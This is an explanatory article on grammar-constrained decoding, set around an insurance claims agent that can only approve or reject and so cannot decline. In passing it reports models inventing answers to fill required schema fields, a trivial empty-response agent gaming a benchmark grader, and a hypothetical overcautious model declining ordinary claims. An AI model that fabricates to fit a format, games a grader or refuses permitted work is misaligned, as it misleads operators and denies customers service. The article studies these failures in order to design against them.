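# Refusal and abstention when a grammar forbids free-text output

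## How a grammar limits what a language model can output

Suppose an insurer uses a large language model to settle small claims. The model reads each claim file and writes a command, which the insurer's payment software carries out. The software accepts only two commands: approve(claim, amount) pays the customer, and reject(claim, reason) closes the claim without payment. One claim includes an invoice that looks forged. The letterhead is blurred and the total doesn't match the items, though an honest garage could have made a bad scan and an arithmetic mistake. A chat model shown this file would probably write that it can't tell whether the invoice is real and that a person should look at it. The claims model can't write that, so it has to either pay a claim that may be fraudulent or reject one that may be honest.

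An AI agent is a model connected to software that acts on its output. The commands available to the claims agent make up its action language, and each command that does something in the world, such as paying a claim, is a domain action. A grammar, which is a formal set of rules for which strings the model may output, defines the action language. Whether such an agent can refuse a task or report that it is unsure depends on how the grammar constrains the model as it generates text.

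### Tokens, refusals in words and tool calls

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. A token is a fixed string, often a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama 3.1 runs to about 128,000 entries, according to Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. A sampler picks one token from it, adds the token to the text, and the process repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, write one step as

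α = LLM(Sₜ, θ), sₜ₊₁ ~ Categorical(α)

where Sₜ is the text so far, θ stands for the model's trained parameters, α is the distribution and sₜ₊₁ is the token drawn from it.

A chat model generates a refusal token by token, like any other output. Its developers have trained it so that, after certain requests, the most likely tokens are those that begin a sentence like "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", the sample refusal in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The refusal can appear only if the sampler is allowed to pick those tokens.

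Agents act through tool calls. A tool is a function in the developer's software that the model may request, and a tool call is model output that names the tool and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends back the result, and the model writes a final answer or makes another call. Only the application executes code, so money leaves the insurer's account at the third step, when the software acts on the string "approve".

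The tool list reaches the model as text too. *Define tools*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, shows how the interface builds a prompt containing each tool's name, description and expected arguments. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the model then generates its call one token at a time, nothing guarantees that the call will have the right structure. Constrained decoding guarantees the structure by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the grammar.

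### From a grammar to blocked tokens

The claims agent's grammar fits in a few lines. An arrow means "consists of", a vertical bar means "or", and text in quotation marks appears exactly as written.

```
command  →  "approve(" claim ", " amount ")"
         |  "reject("  claim ", " reason ")"
claim    →  four digits
amount   →  one to five digits
reason   →  "not_covered" | "lapsed" | "duplicate" | "forged"
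```

Many builders would write the same rules as a JSON schema. JSON is a common text format for data with named fields, and a schema lists the fields an object must have and the values each may take. The difference is mostly notation, since OpenAI converts every schema into a grammar before using it. Its function-calling interface also accepts a grammar directly.

To enforce the rules quickly, an engine compiles them into a finite-state machine. Willard and Louf use the textbook definition, which has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet of characters, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state, and a set of accepting states in which a string may end. A state records everything about the text so far that affects what may come next. For example, the claims machine is in a state that allows only a digit after "approve(4417, " and in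 one that allows only the four listed reasons after "reject(4417, ".

The table traces one output through the machine, assuming for simplicity that each command word, digit and bracket is one token, and that a comma and its space together are one token.

| Text so far | Tokens allowed next | Token sampled |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | approve, reject | approve |
| approve | opening bracket | opening bracket |
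| approve( | any digit | 4, and then 4, 1, 7 under the same rule |
| approve(4417 | comma | comma |
| approve(4417, | any digit | 1 |
| approve(4417, 1 | any digit, closing bracket | 2, and then 8, 0 under the same rule |
| approve(4417, 1280 | any digit, closing bracket | closing bracket |
| approve(4417, 1280) | end of text | end of text |

At each row, the engine applies a mask that sets the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. Dong and colleagues note that the allowed tokens now share all of the probability but keep their proportions relative to one another, so the model still chooses among them. Given the forged-looking invoice, the model might have put most of its probability on "I" or "This", the first word of a sentence saying it can't decide. Neither word is in the first row of the table, so the sampler picks "approve"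 or "reject".

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts masking, which prevents a token from being output, with methods that only change token probabilities, under which a discouraged token can still appear. If the engine is exact, masking guarantees that every completed output belongs to the language. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) state in the formal treatment in *CRANE* that every partial output under a grammar is also the beginning of some valid string. The model therefore cannot abandon a command partway through and say something else.

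*Decode-Time Grammars* also gives a way to measure how much choice a mask leaves, which is to add up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A step with one allowed token adds zero. The output traced above comes to about 31 bits, compared with about 220 for thirteen unconstrained tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Exactly one of those 31 bits comes from the choice between paying and not paying, and the rest come from digits.

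Compilation is harder with a real vocabulary than in the table, because tokens do not line up with the parts of a grammar. A vocabulary might contain "(4" as a single token, which covers a bracket and the first digit of a claim number. Willard and Louf handle this by running each token through the machine character by character, starting from every state that can read its first character. They add the token to the list of each starting state from which the run succeeds. Their example uses a grammar for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start only "A" is blocked. After ".2" the mask also blocks "." and ".2", since a number has at most one decimal point. The engine builds these lists once, before generation, and then finds the allowed tokens by looking up the current state, which on average takes the same time however large the vocabulary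 is.

A finite-state machine is enough for the claims language, where nothing nests. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count how many brackets are still open. For such formats, engines use a pushdown automaton, a state machine with a memory, called a stack, that records which rules are still open. The number of possible stacks is unlimited, so an engine cannot prepare a mask for each one. Dong and colleagues found that, with a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, the engine had to check the whole stack for only 1,134 tokens, less than 1%, and could decide in advance whether to allow the rest.

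### Why builders want this

The most common reason to constrain a model's output with a grammar is that other software has to read it. Red Hat, a software company, gives the example of a program that needs one of the words "red", "blue" or "green" and receives "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option." A person would see the answer immediately, but a program that compares the whole output with those three words finds no match. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the problems developers meet when they rely on careful prompting: invalid JSON, missing fields and inconsistent data types, all of which require retries.

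A grammar also prevents the model from inventing commands. Without one, the claims model might write hold(4417) or ask_manager(4417), although the payment software has no function by either name. A programmer would consider this a bug, but ask_manager(4417) would have been the most sensible output for the forged-looking invoice. The grammar blocks it just as it blocks a typing error, unless the builder has included a command for declining.

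A grammar also limits what actions the agent can take. A safety reviewer of the claims agent has two functions to examine, and can see from the grammar that no single payment will exceed 99,999. OpenAI's function-calling guide recommends designing tools to "make invalid states unrepresentable". Its counterexample is a light switch with separate settings for on and off, which permits a call that sets both. This control has practical limits. For instance, Anthropic's schemas do not support a minimum or maximum for numbers, so a builder who uses one has to check the payment size in code after the model answers.

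None of this makes the output correct. The claims grammar accepts approve(4471, 1280), which pays a different customer. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already has, which would prevent this particular mistake. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small early model, for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without a constraint, it rambled about 1895 and a place near Paris. With a grammar that allowed only a year beginning with 19, it answered 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928. The grammar made the answer tidier but no more accurate, and it ruled out a response such as "I don't know."

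### How much of the output the grammar covers

Products described as "structured" differ in how much of the output they constrain, which determines whether a model can still decline in words.

When a grammar covers the whole output, the model can write only what the grammar allows. Red Hat's list of three colours works this way in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and so does the claims agent as described here. A builder can get nearly the same effect by requiring tool calls. In Anthropic's interface, a setting called "any" requires the model to call one of the supplied tools, and adding strict checking of arguments guarantees that the call fits the schema. The interface begins the model's message for it, so the model cannot write an explanation before the call, even when explicitly prompted to. Claude Mythos Preview does not support this setting and returns an error when a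 developer tries to force a call.

A grammar that covers only tool arguments is looser. By default, the model may write text or call a tool, and the grammar applies once a call begins. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that allows ordinary text while it checks for registered tags, such as the string that opens a call to a particular tool. When a tag appears, the engine switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments, and it returns to free text when the arguments are complete. A claims agent built this way could write two sentences about the suspicious invoice without calling a tool. But if the insurer's program processes only tool calls, the explanation goes unread and the claim remains unresolved.

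A grammar that constrains only the final message the application reads leaves the model free to reason or call tools first. Anthropic offers this separately from its strict checking of tool arguments, and developers can use both in one request. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask applies from then on. An agent with this setup could discuss the evidence of forgery at length in prose, but if its final message must be an approval or a rejection, the payment software never reads its doubts. Some providers let a safety refusal override the schema, but uncertainty about an invoice is not that kind of safety problem.

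### Enforcing a format and asking for one

A developer can also use the prompt alone, without a mask, to tell the model to answer only with approve or reject. A well-trained model usually complies, but the rate varies widely. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas in 2024, a model trained to follow them did so 93% of the time, and the same model with constrained decoding reached 100%. The gap was much larger for the open models that Li and colleagues tested on a public benchmark of tool calling. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced arguments that fitted the schema 67% of the time without enforcement and 100% with it. Enforcement also raised the share of correct calls from 59% to 81%, but nearly a fifth of the calls were still wrong despite fitting the schema.

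Some output modes only partly enforce a developer's format, and their names do not always make clear what they guarantee. According to OpenAI's guide to its newer feature, the older "JSON mode" ensures that the output is valid JSON, but not that it has the fields the developer specified. Tool calls without strict checking are "best effort". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 for its passengers but may get the word "two" without enforcement. Anthropic warns that even with enforcement, a response cut off at its length limit may be incomplete, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization.

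Asking for a format without enforcing it is unreliable, but this can help an agent that should sometimes decline, because no mask limits which tokens it can output. Given the invoice that looks forged, the model can disregard its instructions and write that it cannot decide. The insurer's program then fails to parse the sentence and reports an error, which is a poor way to flag a claim but may lead someone to open the file. Once the builder enforces the grammar, the error no longer occurs, and the same claim ends in a well-formed payment or rejection.

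## Refusing, abstaining, asking and escalating

If the claims model could write freely about the forged-looking invoice, it might begin with "I can't", and a claims handler would read on to find out why and what to do. Payment software reads only the command, so the builder has to decide in advance which kinds of "I can't" the software should distinguish. At least six kinds call for different responses.

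| Meaning | Example from the claims desk | What the software should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "I will not" | A manager's note tells the agent to reject a claim as lapsed, although the customer has paid every premium | Stop, and send the instruction to someone who can review it |
| Abstention: "I do not know" | The invoice may be a forgery or an honest garage's bad scan | Find better evidence or a better judge |
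| Infeasibility: "no command fits" | The customer has withdrawn the claim | Pass the file to another system, or tell the developer that a command is missing |
| Clarification: "tell me more" | The customer left out the date of the accident | Ask the customer, then run the model again with the answer |
| Escalation: "someone else must decide" | A valid claim is for 40,000, and the agent may settle only up to 10,000 | Hold the claim until a person with authority answers |
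| Wait: "nothing for now" | An engineer's report is due tomorrow | Run the model again when the report arrives |

Suppose the software receives one general code for all six cases and responds by running the model again. Retrying works for the late report once it has arrived, but not for the withdrawn claim, because still no command fits. It is dangerous for the manager's note because every retry draws a new sample. If the model refuses with 90% probability on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one wrongful rejection in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sending all six cases to a claims handler would avoid that risk, but the handler would spend time asking for dates that customers could have supplied.

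The labels can overlap because refusal, abstention and infeasibility are reasons for not acting, while clarification, escalation and waiting are next steps. With the suspicious invoice, the model abstains because it can't determine whether the invoice is fraudulent, and it may also escalate because a fraud investigator could. A model can escalate even when the answer is clear, as with the valid claim for 40,000.

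Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, match reasons to next steps in a similar way. They describe three gaps that should make an agent pause:

- A specification gap exists when the user hasn't supplied something the command needs. Told to "give Sarah a bonus", a payroll agent doesn't know which Sarah, how much or why, so it should ask for exactly those details.
- A verification gap exists when the agent cannot confirm a fact on which the action depends. It should make one limited check and hand the task to a person if the check fails.
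- An authority gap exists when the action would make a serious commitment that nobody has explicitly approved. The agent should state what it is about to do and ask for approval.

This scheme suits tasks that become acceptable once the missing information or approval is supplied. It doesn't cover refusal in the sense used here. The manager who wants an honest customer's claim rejected can supply every detail and explicitly approve the rejection, but rejecting the claim would be just as wrong with all three gaps filled.

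### Hard cases

The command reject(claim, reason) is a domain action, even though its name sounds like a refusal. When the software runs it, the claim is closed, whereas a model refusal leaves the claim open and undecided. A model can even refuse a manager's instruction to reject a claim.

The confusion also makes the insurer's records less reliable. If the agent has no other way to express doubt, `reject(4417, forged)` might mean that it found convincing evidence of forgery or that the file was too confusing for it to approve payment. Anyone who later uses the log to count forgeries will include both kinds of rejection.

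In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic calls refusal a "null action", which means either remaining passive or explaining that the action would violate the model's principles. Anthropic argues that a model can always obey all of its absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, because refusal is always available. An insurance claim is very unlikely to raise those prohibitions, but refusal is not available in the claims language, because neither of its commands leaves the claim alone or explains an objection.

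Approving a smaller payment doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is only half sure a 1,280 invoice is genuine might write approve(4417, 640) to express its doubt. The software will pay 640, which is wrong whether the invoice is genuine or forged.

Waiting is harder to classify. BrowserGym is a research environment in which agents operate a web browser, and its command list, *Action space*, includes noop(), described as "Do nothing". A brief wait is usually harmless while a web page loads. At an insurer, a wait withholds a domain action but can still affect the customer, who may need the money to get a car back on the road. If the system closes any file left untouched for thirty days, enough waits amount to a rejection. The agent should wait only if it expects something specific to arrive and the delay is tolerable, and should otherwise escalate.

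Deciding in advance what happens if nobody replies can limit the harm from delay. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work shared between people and agents, provides for short questions with a fixed list of answers, a deadline and a default. In its example, a personnel bot asks whether adoption carries the same parental leave as birth, and the default is "needs-case-by-case", which commits the employer to nothing. If a claims agent's question defaulted to rejection, a customer could lose a claim because an adjuster had the day off. The format also suits an agent that cannot write prose, since a grammar can define a question with fixed answers as easily as it defines a payment.

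An empty argument list can be a complete answer, and it is the only correct form for a command that takes no arguments. But an empty list can be ambiguous when the list could also have contained items. If the insurer added a command damage(claim, parts), in which the agent lists the damaged parts it can see in a photograph, an empty parts list could mean that the car is undamaged or that the photograph is too dark to read. The software will treat the car as undamaged in both cases, so a model that can't read the photograph needs a different output.

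Automated tests can make the same mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an audit of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which a trivial agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o. The grader compared results with the expected ones and could not distinguish a correct decision to do nothing from a failure to do anything.

Silence raises a similar problem. An agent that stops silently avoids paying a forger, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an observer cannot tell a justified pause from a crash unless the agent leaves a record. Shahid and colleagues' protocol requires a considered "I should not decide this" to look different from silence, a timeout or a failure. An operator who sees only that the claims agent has stopped will probably restart it, which brings back the problem of retries. A silent stop is therefore not a decline option,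 even when stopping was right.

### How researchers draw the lines

Researchers use "abstention" for quite different sets of behaviour. The broadest definition considered here comes from Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on language models that decline to answer. They define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and include expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals to avoid harm. They exclude responses that ignore or reframe the question, which they treat as failures to follow instructions. Their formal version scores abstention from 0, a normal answer, to 1, a full abstention:

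r(x, y) = 1 if any of a(x), c(x, y) or h(x, y) is 0

r(x, y) = 0 if all three are 1

r(x, y) = M(a, c, h) otherwise

Here x is the query and y is the model's proposed response. The function a measures how answerable the query is, c measures the model's confidence in the response, and h measures how well the query and response fit human values. The system's designer chooses M, the rule for combining intermediate scores.

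This definition works reasonably well for a chatbot, whose user can read the explanation, but it is too coarse for a program that acts on r alone. A claim with no accident date could score 1 because a is 0, and the manager's improper instruction could score 1 because h is 0. The program would receive the same number for both, although the first case needs a question to the customer and the second needs an investigation of the manager.

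*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention much more narrowly. The benchmark tests methods for controlling model behaviour, and its section on tools gives an agent three choices. The agent should call a tool if the right one is available and the user has supplied every required argument, ask for clarification if an argument is missing, and abstain if no available tool can do the job. This kind of abstention corresponds to infeasibility in the table above.

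The test cases for single requests come from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025). They objected that earlier benchmarks checked only whether a model had made a call, and ignored what it did when it hadn't. They started with questions that a tool could answer and had a language model write two variants. One omitted a required detail, so the model should ask a follow-up question. The other was a request for something related that the tool couldn't provide, such as a student's grades when the tool held only student records, so the model should say that it can't answer.

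Cai and colleagues added a second turn that supplies the missing detail or tool, then checked whether the agent made the right tool call. When its prompt described the desired behaviour, the open model Qwen3-8B made the right first decision in 40.5% of cases, but made both the right first decision and the right later call in only 24.5%. One method of adjusting the model's internal activations raised the first score slightly, to 42%, but lowered the second to 16.25%.

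Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a third definition in *AGENTABSTAIN*, a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks with tools. They count both refusals and requests for clarification as abstention, as long as the agent states them explicitly when it finishes. Halting silently partway through does not count, nor does taking a critical action while expressing doubts about it.

The three definitions give different results for claim 4417, the one with the suspicious invoice. For this comparison, the agent may write prose as well as use its two commands, and its task is to settle the claim. The file contains the claim number and the amount.

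| Agent's response | Wen and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that it cannot tell whether the invoice is genuine, and makes no call | Abstention | Error: it should have made a call | Abstention |
| Asks the customer for the original invoice | Unclear: a question is not among their five types of abstention | Error: no required argument was missing | Abstention |
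| Stops without writing anything | Not abstention | Error | Not abstention |
| Writes approve(4417, 1280) and adds that the invoice looks odd | At most partial abstention | Call | Not abstention |

The first row matters most for the insurer. Under Cai and colleagues' rules, the agent should settle the claim because it has a tool that can do so and every argument the tool needs. Someone could reply that the right tool is `refer`, which the language lacks, and that the agent should therefore abstain. Either way, the rules depend on whether the agent can form a suitable call, not on whether it has good evidence for making one. That is reasonable in a test of tool selection, but an insurer that adopted the same three categories would have no category for doubt about the evidence.

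If the grammar includes refer(claim, reason), the agent declines by making a call. A test that counts every call as a failure to abstain would then mark the best response to claim 4417 as an error. For an agent that can output only commands, it is more useful to distinguish domain actions from all other commands.

### What a decline must convey

The receiver of a decline may be a person, the payment software or another agent. Whatever form the decline takes, the receiver needs to know at least that no domain action was taken, why, and who should act next.

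*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a stop message has to survive when one AI agent passes work to another. In the paper's tasks, a reviewing agent correctly identified an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. A model then wrote a handoff note, and another agent used the note to choose an action without seeing the full policy. The researchers describe a complete stop message with four fields: a label saying the action must stop, the unmet requirement, the authority who can resolve it, and a permitted fallback.

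The researchers gave each of 64 notes, most of which had lost this information, to two agent setups, for 128 runs per version. Agents took a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs with the unrepaired notes and in none with all four fields restored. The stop label mattered most. When the researchers restored everything except the label, agents recognised the restriction in only 40.6% of runs and took a forbidden action in 7%. When any one of the other three fields was left out instead, recognition stayed above 90% and agents took no forbidden actions. In a separate comparison, adding the label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding the unmet requirement alone left them at 73.4%.

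The design partly explains this result, because the agents' baseline policy treated explicit blocks as binding and caveats as optional. But payment software interprets its input at least as literally, so a decline has to state that no payment or rejection has happened and that none should follow yet. The experiment is weaker evidence about the other fields, because it measured whether agents avoided forbidden actions, and leaving a claim in a queue forever would pass that test.

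The appropriate next step in the first table depends on the reason for stopping, but models that can write prose don't always give a reason. In simulated personnel and server-management tasks, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured how often an agent that stopped also named the specific condition it was waiting for. Without any instruction about pausing, Llama 3.1 8B named the condition in 49.2% of its stops and Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%, as judged by another model. A grammar can require a reason but can't ensure that the reason is true.

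The customer and the insurer may need different amounts of explanation. Anthropic allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining, as long as it is open about not helping. An insurer has good reason to do the same, because telling a forger that the blurred letterhead exposed the invoice would help them forge the next one. The insurer can tell the customer that a person is reviewing the claim and give the reason only to the fraud team.

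The model's output need not name who acts next. If the software always sends refer(4417, invoice_unclear) to the fraud team, the reason determines the recipient. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of public material about AI agents, argues that a handoff is meaningful only if it is known what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence they get and what it stops. It also warns that a person who sees only the agent's summary may miss whatever the agent missed. The fraud team should therefore receive the invoice itself along with the two-word reason. The insurer must also exempt referred claims from the rule that closes untouched files after thirty days, so that refer actually stops the process.

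## Why a grammar with no way to decline forces an action

The mask shifts whatever probability the claims model gave to declining onto approve and reject. A short calculation shows how large that change is.

### What blocking does to the probabilities

At each step the model gives every token v a probability p(v). If A is the set of tokens the grammar allows next, the total probability of those tokens is

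α = Σ p(v), summed over all v in A

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass. Once the mask has removed the other tokens, the decoder divides each remaining probability by α, a step called renormalization:

q(v) = p(v) / α if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution q lies from the original p. It is the average of log(q(v)/p(v)), weighted by q. Since q(v)/p(v) equals 1/α for every allowed token, the average is simply

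D(q‖p) = −log α

Suppose the model sees the forged-looking invoice and puts 0.96 of its probability on words that begin a sentence in which it declines to decide. The feasible mass is then 0.04.

| First word | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Any word that begins a decline | 0.96 | 0 |
| approve | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| reject | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Blocking multiplies the probability of each command by 25, which gives a divergence from the original distribution of ln 25, or 3.22 nats (about 4.6 bits). Reddy and colleagues show that no other distribution over the allowed tokens has a smaller divergence from the original. The mask therefore changes the model's probabilities as little as the grammar permits, but with a feasible mass of 0.04 even the smallest possible change is large. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained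 Decoding*, uses the divergence D to bound how far a constraint can move an average score between 0 and 1. The bound is √(D/2), which for 3.22 nats is 1.27. Because this is more than the whole scale, the bound doesn't exclude any change in the score.

A second model might give 0.75 to approve and 0.25 to reject from the start. Its feasible mass is 1, so blocking doesn't change its probabilities, and its output is the same as the first model's. The insurer can't tell the models apart by running the claim again, because each would approve it about 75 times in 100, or every time if the decoder always picks the most likely allowed token. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compares agents by the probabilities of their actions, which it defines after masking because the masked distribution is what the agent sends to its environment. By that definition, the two models behave identically on this claim.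 They differ only in feasible mass, which a builder could log as a warning signal.

The 0.75 should not be read as confidence. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options with the answers they wrote out, and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers. Judging a model's answers by first-token probabilities is especially doubtful, according to the paper, on sensitive questions, where models are likely to refuse.

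A low feasible mass doesn't always mean the model would have declined. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON. The model would normally have begun with a word like "Ok", so the opening brace had a very low probability even though the question was easy. Under the mask, it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct 14. It got 14 when it could first write a draft without constraints. Similarly, a claims model about to write "I recommend paying this claim" would have a low feasible mass without being uncertain about the claim.

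### Blocking one token at a time

A command takes several tokens, and each adds a penalty of −log α. Reddy and colleagues call the expected total the projection tax. The mask also distorts the choice between complete commands, because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model was to write one.

Suppose the model would often follow "approve" with "only if the original invoice arrives", so the opening bracket has a probability of 0.2 after "approve" but 0.9 after "reject". Ignoring later tokens, the model's probability of writing a complete command without the mask is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 for an approval and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for a rejection, so 60% of its complete commands would be rejections. With the mask, 75% are still approvals, because the decoder selects "approve" before the mask blocks the condition that would have followed.

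*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows only 0s after a leading 0, which leaves 17 valid strings. A model that picks digits at random should produce 00000 once in every 17 valid strings, but masking makes it do so half the time.

*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the ideal as any two valid outputs keeping the probability ratio that the model gave them. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the rule that achieves this, which is to weight each token by the probability that the model would finish a valid string after writing it. With this correction, the claims agent would reject the claim 60% of the time instead of 25%. It would still never decline to act, because the correction only redistributes probability among valid commands.

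The distortion can also cause errors when the language contains a suitable command. *ORDER* (2026), a benchmark for robots, had small models write plans as behaviour trees, a format that specifies which steps a robot should try and in what order. Enforcing the full grammar at every token produced plans that compiled but did the wrong thing. Forcing only the opening of the output, which stopped the models from beginning in prose, worked better.

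### From probabilities to a forced action

The calculation shows that probability moves, but not that anyone is worse off. To reach a harmful or arbitrary action, the argument needs some or all of these premises:

1. For some inputs, no command in the language is acceptable.
2. For some inputs, the model would decline if it could write freely.
3. The decoder must output a command from the language.
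4. Software executes the command it receives.

Calling a forced action harmful is different from calling it arbitrary. The valid claim for 40,000 exceeds the agent's limit of 10,000, so approving it exceeds the agent's authority, and rejecting it denies a customer money the insurer owes. If the decoder must output one of these commands and the software executes it, the result is harmful whatever the model would have written in free text. Whether the model would have declined matters only for deciding whether the grammar caused the harm.

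Claim 4417, the one with the suspicious invoice, shows how an action can be arbitrary. The invoice is either genuine or forged, so one of the two commands is right, but the model has no grounds for choosing between them. If half of such invoices are forged, and the forced choice is unrelated to which ones, the agent gets half of the claims wrong whether it approves 75% of them or 10%.

| Outcome | No acceptable command | Model would decline | Decoder must output a command | Software executes it |
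|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Needed | Needed only to blame the grammar | Needed | Needed |
| Arbitrary action | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

An arbitrary choice can depend on details unrelated to the claim. Le renamed only a field in a JSON schema and kept the structure the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, the new name raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 89% and lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 60.5% to 48%. Those models were answering questions rather than making forced choices, but renaming `approve` to `pay` could plausibly change the three-to-one split in the claims example too.

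Researchers who study the values of language models have run into the same difficulty. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The answers suggested that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that option.

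Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends heavily on how the question is designed. But *Utility Engineering* swapped the order of the options and pooled many answers, so a model with no leaning should have come out near 50–50. Both results could be right. The claims model, for example, leans three to one towards approval but gives 96% of its probability to declining, and a forced choice shows only the three-to-one leaning.

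Forced answers also mix strong preferences with weak ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. Counting only the decisive answers generally made the models' stated values better predictors of their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. An insurer can't filter a log of approvals and rejections this way, because the log doesn't show which decisions the model would have declined to make.

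### Inputs with no acceptable command

An insurer could filter out unsuitable claims before they reach the model. One rule could send every claim above 10,000 to a person, and another could remove withdrawn claims from the queue. These filters work when a program can detect the problem from the data. They are much less useful for the blurred invoice, because noticing that it may be either forged or badly scanned takes the same judgement the insurer wanted from the model. A filter capable of that judgement would itself be a model with a decline option, placed before the grammar. OpenAI tells developers to plan for unsuitable input and warns that a model can make things up to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to the task.

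Another possibility is to make every command harmless, but whether a command is harmless depends on how others use the result. If the agent only moved claims between queues that people read, a wrong command would waste a few minutes. In *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), models filled in a form about the public reaction to a social-media post. They could see that the post had 870 replies but not what any of them said. Usman points out that a wrong label for the mood of the replies can do harm if a moderation agent acts on these invented opinions.

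One of the commands is always the least bad, and the model should choose it, but that choice can still be expensive. Suppose the insurer counts a wrongful payment or a wrongful rejection on claim 4417 as a loss of 1,280. If the invoice is equally likely to be genuine or forged, either command has an expected loss of 640. If a claims handler could settle the question for 50, the lack of a refer command raises the insurer's expected loss by 590.

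Forcing a choice can help when the language contains the right command. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that blocking invalid outputs can improve the content of answers as well as their format, because it shifts probability towards valid ones. Dividing by α can never make a valid output less likely. Suppose an overcautious model gives the same probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 for an ordinary claim that the insurer ought to pay. It would almost always decline without the mask, but would pay the customer three times out of four with it. The calculation is the same as for the suspicious invoice, so a low feasible mass alone can't show whether forcing the model was a mistake.

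### Models that would have acted anyway

A grammar with no way to decline changes little for a model that rarely declines anyway. In Usman's test, Llama 3.1 8B made up a reaction in 95% of its prose answers, so forcing an answer could hardly make it worse. GPT-5.5 did so in only 2%, so the same constraint could make it much less honest.

This objection limits the harm caused by the grammar, but the customer is no better off. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 claims have no acceptable command, and that the model would have declined 18 of them in free text. With the grammar, all 30 end in a wrong payment or rejection. The 18 are forced actions, and a suitable command for declining could prevent them if the model used it. The other 12 need a better model or a check outside it, because this model would have acted on them even if it could decline.

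### Unintended ways out of a grammar

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models call a tool when none is suitable. Lee made sure that the grammar allowed the answer "None", and writes that abstention would otherwise be "physically impossible". Usman's results are consistent with this. When the prompt only requested the form, Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored it in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't complete it. Usman then used a mask to enforce the form on five open models, which made up a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. Those models had mostly done so in prose too, so the experiment doesn't show that a mask makes an honest model dishonest. GPT-5.5 went from making up a reaction in 2% of trials to 100% when the form had required fields, but that form was also only requested, not enforced.

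Even so, "physically impossible" is slightly too strong as a general description. A mask doesn't guarantee that the model finishes its output or that the output means what the builder intended.

Truncation is the simplest exception. Standard engines don't track how many tokens a valid ending needs, so they stop at the length limit and often leave a fragment that software can't parse (Kato and Tarashima, *TruncProof*, 2026). Raising the limit may not help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised it from 512 to 4,096 tokens in JSON tests, with little effect on how often the output satisfied the schema. The decoder could keep opening nested objects, each valid, without getting closer to the end. Kato and Tarashima's engine avoids truncation by also blocking any token after which no valid ending would fit within the limit.

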